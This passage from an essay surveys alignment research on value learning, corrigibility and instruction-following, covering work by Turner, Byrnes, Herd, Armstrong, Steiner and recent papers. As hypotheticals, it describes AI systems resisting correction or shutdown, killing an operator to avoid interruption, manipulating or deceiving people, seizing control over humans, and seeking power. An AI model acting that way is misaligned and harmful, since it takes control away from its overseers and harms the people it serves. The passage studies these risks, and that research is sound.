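In his example game, a person can choose donuts or dogs when the system is off. When it is on, the system chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs. If it always chooses pancakes, someone who likes pancakes best gains from switching it on, but someone who likes dogs best loses the chance to choose them. If the system let each person choose, it would obstruct neither of them.

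Turner used this idea to explain why people want corrigible systems. Nobody can be sure of getting a person's values exactly right, but if she can still correct the system, she is protected across many of the goals she might turn out to have. He thus accepted the series' doubt about specifying values, and he thanked Shah and 17 other people for comments. But he did not think corrigibility was enough, because a system that never resisted correction might still act too fast for anyone to correct it.

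Turner's definition needs a function that takes any goal and returns what a person would do to pursue it, given her real abilities. This is the same function as Armstrong's planner. A commenter noticed that the definition relies heavily on this function, because running it backwards turns a person's behaviour into a set of possible goals. Turner had already conceded that nobody can write the function down, but argued that this did not matter because he was offering a way to think about alignment, not a method. That is a fair defence, but anyone who wanted to measure obstruction in practice would need a mistake model.

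In 2022, Byrnes divided plans for brain-like AI into two groups. In the first, which he called controlled AGI, builders decide what the system should try to do and then give it that motivation. In the second, social-instinct AGI, they build in something like the drives that make people care about one another. He put ambitious value learning in the first group, along with most other safety plans, as one answer to the question of what the system should try to do. He left that question aside because he thought nobody had a good plan for reliably giving a system any chosen motivation.

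He tentatively proposed training many small models, each of which scores the system's thoughts on one quality, such as "this plan involves me being helpful" or "this plan will reduce global warming". The system would then act on plans with good scores. Simply adding up the scores would be dangerous. A plan that scores −10 for helpfulness, −10 for honesty and +100 for reducing global warming would total 80 and beat a plan that scores 5 on each. If no single score could count for more than 10, the first plan's total would be −10 and it would lose.

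People would train these models by labelling examples, perhaps in videos. This avoids inferring values from everything a person does, because the labels supply the assumptions that Armstrong's theorem requires. But labelling creates what Byrnes called the first-person problem. A video of Alice deceiving Bob could teach a system to dislike deception in general, when its builders wanted it to dislike being deceptive itself. A system that dislikes deception in general might try to take control of people to stop them lying.

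Byrnes was fairly optimistic that builders could make a system want something as abstract as "human flourishing", but less sure that they should let it pursue a fixed version of that idea without limit. The idea is a bundle of learned associations, and no possible future matches it perfectly. The best match the system could bring about might be an endless game of *The Sims*, with no real people. Shah wanted continuing feedback for similar reasons. Byrnes considered having the system stop whenever its idea of flourishing became unclear, but a system that stopped too often would be useless, and its programmers would probably make it less cautious until it did something. He pursued the second path in his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which assumes that someone has worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and asks him what reward function to write.

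Herd argued most directly for a more modest aim in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). He proposed that the only motive of the first very general AI systems should be to do what their operators mean by their instructions and to check with them before acting. Such a system has to learn what people mean by what they say, but not what they ultimately want.

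He compared it to a good employee. If her boss tells her to increase sales of one product, she does not do it by taking customers from another, because he might not want that. Even if she is certain that he badly wants a holiday, she does not clear his diary without asking.

Herd expected operators to use a partly aligned system to improve its own alignment. They could instruct it to tell the truth about its goals, ask how it would interpret commands, and shut it down and rebuild it if they disliked the answers. He estimated that language models already understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. That rate would not be enough without these checks, because a system that is right 90% of the time has only about a 12% chance of understanding 20 instructions in a row.

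Herd warned that a system that took its goal to an extreme might kill its operator after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it. A goal of following all future instructions also conflicts with shutting down on command. He hoped that AI would improve slowly enough for people to find such problems while the system was still weak. Even then, obedient systems would give great power to whoever commanded them, and he thought the most likely outcome was technical success followed by social failure.

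Herd wanted more discussion of instruction-following, and in a footnote he listed ambitious value learning among the aims that people already discussed more often. He agreed with Shah that people can build useful AI without first deciding what the far future should look like. But he expected fully general AI to have explicit goals, which Shah hoped to avoid, and he wanted builders to choose a safer goal. He described his proposal as a subset of corrigibility in Christiano's sense, so he drew on the series mainly for the name of an approach he rejected.

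In a follow-up, *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target*, Herd was less confident than before that instruction following would be easy to achieve and more confident that developers would try it. He called it the main target in practice. A reader asked what would happen if an operator told such a system to go away and do the right thing. The system would then need to know what the right thing is, which is the question the proposal had postponed. Herd has accepted that instruction following avoids the difficulties of value alignment only partly and temporarily. He thinks it tolerates errors better, because the system can ask questions and the operator can explain.

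### Agendas that kept the ambitious aim

Armstrong had proved that behaviour cannot reveal preferences without further assumptions, and he spent 2019 looking for adequate ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents his agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI system does most of the inferring and people supply the definitions and assumptions it needs.

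Armstrong started from what he called partial preferences. These exist in a person's head when she imagines two situations that differ in one respect, for instance when she thinks she would rather be rich than poor. To find them, an observer has to know how she pictures the world as well as what she does. Armstrong explained in *Ultra-simplified research agenda* why this is hard to program. People understand one another's minds instinctively, and abilities that people use without thinking are often the hardest to spell out for a machine.

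The next step is to combine the partial preferences into one utility function, using the person's preferences about her own preferences to adjust the weights. Suppose Alice gives a weight of 4 to finishing her paper and 5 to avoiding the tedium today, so she should wait. If she would also prefer not to be someone who puts things off, and the procedure halves the weight of any preference she would rather not have, then avoiding tedium counts for 2.5 and she should work.

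An attractive feature of the plan is that Alice supplies the mistake model. But somebody still has to decide that the procedure halves a disowned preference rather than deleting it. Armstrong wanted an adequate procedure, even if it was ugly, and hoped the results would be safe under many different choices of this kind. In *Full toy model for preference learning* he applied it to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, partly to find out where it worked badly, and afterwards thought there might be a cleaner way to combine the preferences.

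One reader doubted that machine learning could extend partial preferences to every possible world. He valued happy conscious experiences, but had no idea how to tell which physical systems were having them. Armstrong agreed that present methods could not do this. He assigned the problem to an earlier stage of his agenda, where the system works out what a person's concepts refer to, but this does not answer the philosophical question.

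In his agenda, Armstrong expected many people to reject a machine's account of their true preferences simply because it came from a machine. More troublingly, he thought that if the utility function seemed safe, its builders might want the system to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less. Advocates of corrigibility, by contrast, want a person's objection to overrule the machine.

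Armstrong kept the ambitious aim because he thought nobody could avoid it for ever. If AI comes to determine most of the future, he argued, somebody will have answered the question of what people want, even if only by accident. Human supervision can delay this, but as AI grows more powerful, people will face situations unlike any before, and their judgement will become less reliable and easier to manipulate. Shah had used the same unfamiliar situations to argue that people must keep correcting AI systems. They disagreed more about how long human correction can be trusted than about how hard it is to find a utility function. Armstrong gave his approach at least a 10% chance of being possible and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

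In *New year, new research agenda post*, from early 2022, Steiner wanted researchers to "solve value learning first", before anyone builds a superintelligent system. He described this as mostly parallel to ambitious value learning. He agreed with much of the case against ambitious value learning but concluded that researchers should start work on the problem. He wrote that they could not design a satisfactory value learner even with infinite computing power, which is nearly what Christiano had said about the easy goal inference problem.

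Steiner's main argument was that simpler plans also rely on assumptions about people, which fail when a system optimises hard. Suppose a system's model of people leaves out the possibility of manipulating them. If it deceives them and they then rate it highly, it will conclude that they love being deceived. Preventing this requires distinguishing the reactions people endorse from those they would disown, which is already a large part of value learning. Steiner expected that builders would eventually find it quicker to solve the general problem than to repair each failure separately.

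In his sketch of a solution, a system generates a huge number of models of the world, each including a claim about what a person values. One model might describe Steiner as liking dancing and predict that today he will eat, take a bus and dance. The system scores the models by how simple they are, how well they predict events and how well they fit examples that people have labelled as good. It then uses the best models to infer how the person wants to be modelled, adjusts the scoring rules slightly in that direction, and repeats the process.

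The last step addresses Steinhardt and Evans's example of Bob, the smoker. A model in which Bob values cigarettes predicts him well, so it would score highly at first. If the models also show that Bob wants people to treat his smoking as an addiction, the rules shift towards models that treat it that way. This works only if the early models capture Bob's view of himself correctly. If Bob denied that he was addicted, he would probably go on getting cigarettes.

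Steiner admitted that his sketch needed several "miracles", which he listed as research problems. He also accepted that learning values by training a large language model could work. He gave even odds that superintelligent AI would arrive between 2031 and 2049, and said that if it were coming very soon, he would favour keeping humans in control and hoping for the best. By his own reasoning, then, quick progress in AI weakens the case for his plan, even if its arguments are sound.

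Any such plan also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded, but nobody has a list of correct answers about a person's values to check a machine's answers against. A February 2024 post that links to the series' opening essay names this problem in its title, "Value learning in the absence of ground truth".

A reader of *What is ambitious value learning?* had raised a version of this problem in the comments. He found the phrase "true utility function" obscure, because people would always worry that they were making a mistake by some standard they could not properly describe. Shah replied that he was assuming a best way to make such judgements, and therefore a best mistake model, though it need not be independent of people's own judgement. A commenter on Armstrong's agenda went further, arguing that people are physical systems and have preferences only under some way of modelling them. In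 the commenter's view, once someone has chosen the model, there are no further "actual preferences" for the machine to check, and the task was always to model people as they want to be modelled.

Armstrong's theorem shows that an observer cannot recover a hidden reward function, which is less discouraging if there was never one to recover. The whole task is then to choose good assumptions. This is no easier, because a bad choice still produces a system that works against the people it was supposed to serve.

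### Can builders avoid goal-directed AI?

In *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah described two early kinds of reply to the second part of the series. Some people narrowed the set of utility functions under discussion, so that calling a system a utility maximiser would rule out at least some behaviour. Others argued that optimisation processes in general tend to produce goal-directed agents. Researchers had also studied agents with random utility functions in simple mathematical worlds, and found suggestive evidence that such agents seek control over their future. Grace and AI Impacts continued the debate in 2021.

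One commenter on LessWrong made a more practical objection. He had little doubt that the most powerful AI systems would plan towards outcomes, because such systems work best. In his view, giving up on aligning them would mean giving up altogether, since the AI safety community does not decide which designs succeed. This objection does not dispute Shah's mathematics, but it denies that builders have the choice Shah hoped they had. The objection is strong if competition leaves only one workable design, but much weaker if systems that mainly follow instructions are also good enough to sell.

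Byrnes's distinction between kinds of preference offers some middle ground. A system could plan towards outcomes and also care about its own conduct, so that it considers a bad event much worse if it caused it. Shah had used utility functions over an agent's own actions to show that maximising utility can be an empty description. Byrnes wanted to give a system roughly this kind of preference because it would make the system hesitate when in doubt.

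### Agendas that passed the series by

Some recent work starts from the assumption that values are difficult to infer. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) states in one sentence that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone. It credits this point to Armstrong and Mindermann but omits their theorem's qualification about assumptions, and its review of earlier work does not mention the series.

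Cross and colleagues ask how much error in a machine's values people can afford. They imagine a test that limits the share of possible situations in which the machine's values differ from people's. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches:

| Switches | Value to people | Value to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
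| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn, and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system is wrong about only one situation in four, but that is the one it likes best. They describe its choices with a version of the Boltzmann formula, in which a higher k means more optimising power:

probability of a situation ∝ starting probability × exp(k × its value to the system)

If all four situations are equally likely at first, the crash happens 25% of the time when k is 0, about 70% when k is 10, and more than 99% when k is 50.

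Cross and colleagues prove that, if people regard no situation as perfect, a test can exclude every catastrophic set of values only if it allows no errors. With 20 switches there are more than a million situations, and allowing an error in just one of them is enough to let a catastrophic set of values pass. The theorem does not show that training is likely to produce such values. Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard a system optimises, for instance with a quantilizer, as Shah had suggested in 2018. At this small junction, however, a quantilizer that picked at random between the two situations the system ranks highest would still crash the trains half the time.

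In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach. They argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people mean by values, that some values may have no common measure, and that maximising expected utility is a questionable standard for both people and machines. Shah mainly doubted whether anyone could find the right utility function, while they doubt that finding it would be the right goal. They think an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have helped to set. An AI tutor, for example, would follow the ethics of teaching. This is a richer version of the series' proposal that AI systems follow human norms.

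Some researchers propose making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, so that its builders do not have to give it complex values beforehand. They build on a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and others, and on a 2024 framework by Max Harms. The 2015 paper predates the series and came from MIRI, whose picture of AI Shah was arguing against.

Companies that build AI systems now publish rules for how their models should behave. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these documents. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024, sets out which instructions take priority when the company, a developer and a user give conflicting ones. An update in December 2025 added directives about character, such as "love humanity". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, issued in January 2026, runs to about eighty pages and relies more on the model's reasoning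 about ethics than on bans on particular acts. OpenAI has also surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed some of its rules where respondents disagreed with them.

By this account, the companies have returned to writing down what they want, which value learning was supposed to make unnecessary. They can do so because a language model interprets ordinary words using what it has learned from human writing, whereas a hand-written utility function has to be exact. Developers still have to find out whether the model interprets "honesty" or "care" as they do in cases nobody wrote about. Google DeepMind's safety plan, which Shah helped write, puts more weight on helping people judge what a model does.

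*Positive Alignment* contains the clearest recent use of the series' vocabulary. Its authors include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the paper does not speak for their employers. It argues that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm and should also aim to help people flourish. Under the heading "Antecedents in ambitious value learning", it discusses only one antecedent, coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky published in 2004. He proposed that a superintelligent system would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had longer to reflect. The paper's reference list does not include the series.

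Shah used "ambitious value learning" to mean learning a utility function from human behaviour. *What is ambitious value learning?* also mentions the family of ideas that includes Yudkowsky's proposal, but describes them as other attempts to define what an AI system should do. Laukkonen and colleagues use the phrase for the older and broader hope of giving a superintelligent system the right values. They could have taken it from Shah, Christiano or general conversation, so their use of it is poor evidence that they had read the series.

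They still agree with several of its conclusions. They call intent alignment a necessary building block, do not assume that human values converge on one coherent answer, and consider it practically impossible to write flourishing into a fixed reward function. They want users and communities to choose the goals an AI system pursues for them, and to be able to change those goals later.

But they also observe that what people prefer often differs from what is good for them. A user may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. A system that acts on this difference has to decide which of her choices are mistakes, and if it decides wrongly, it becomes the paternalist they warn against. They propose letting her say in advance which of her longer-term goals the system should hold her to. Dai suggested something close to this under the first essay in 2018, and both proposals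 assume that people are right about how they want their lives to go.
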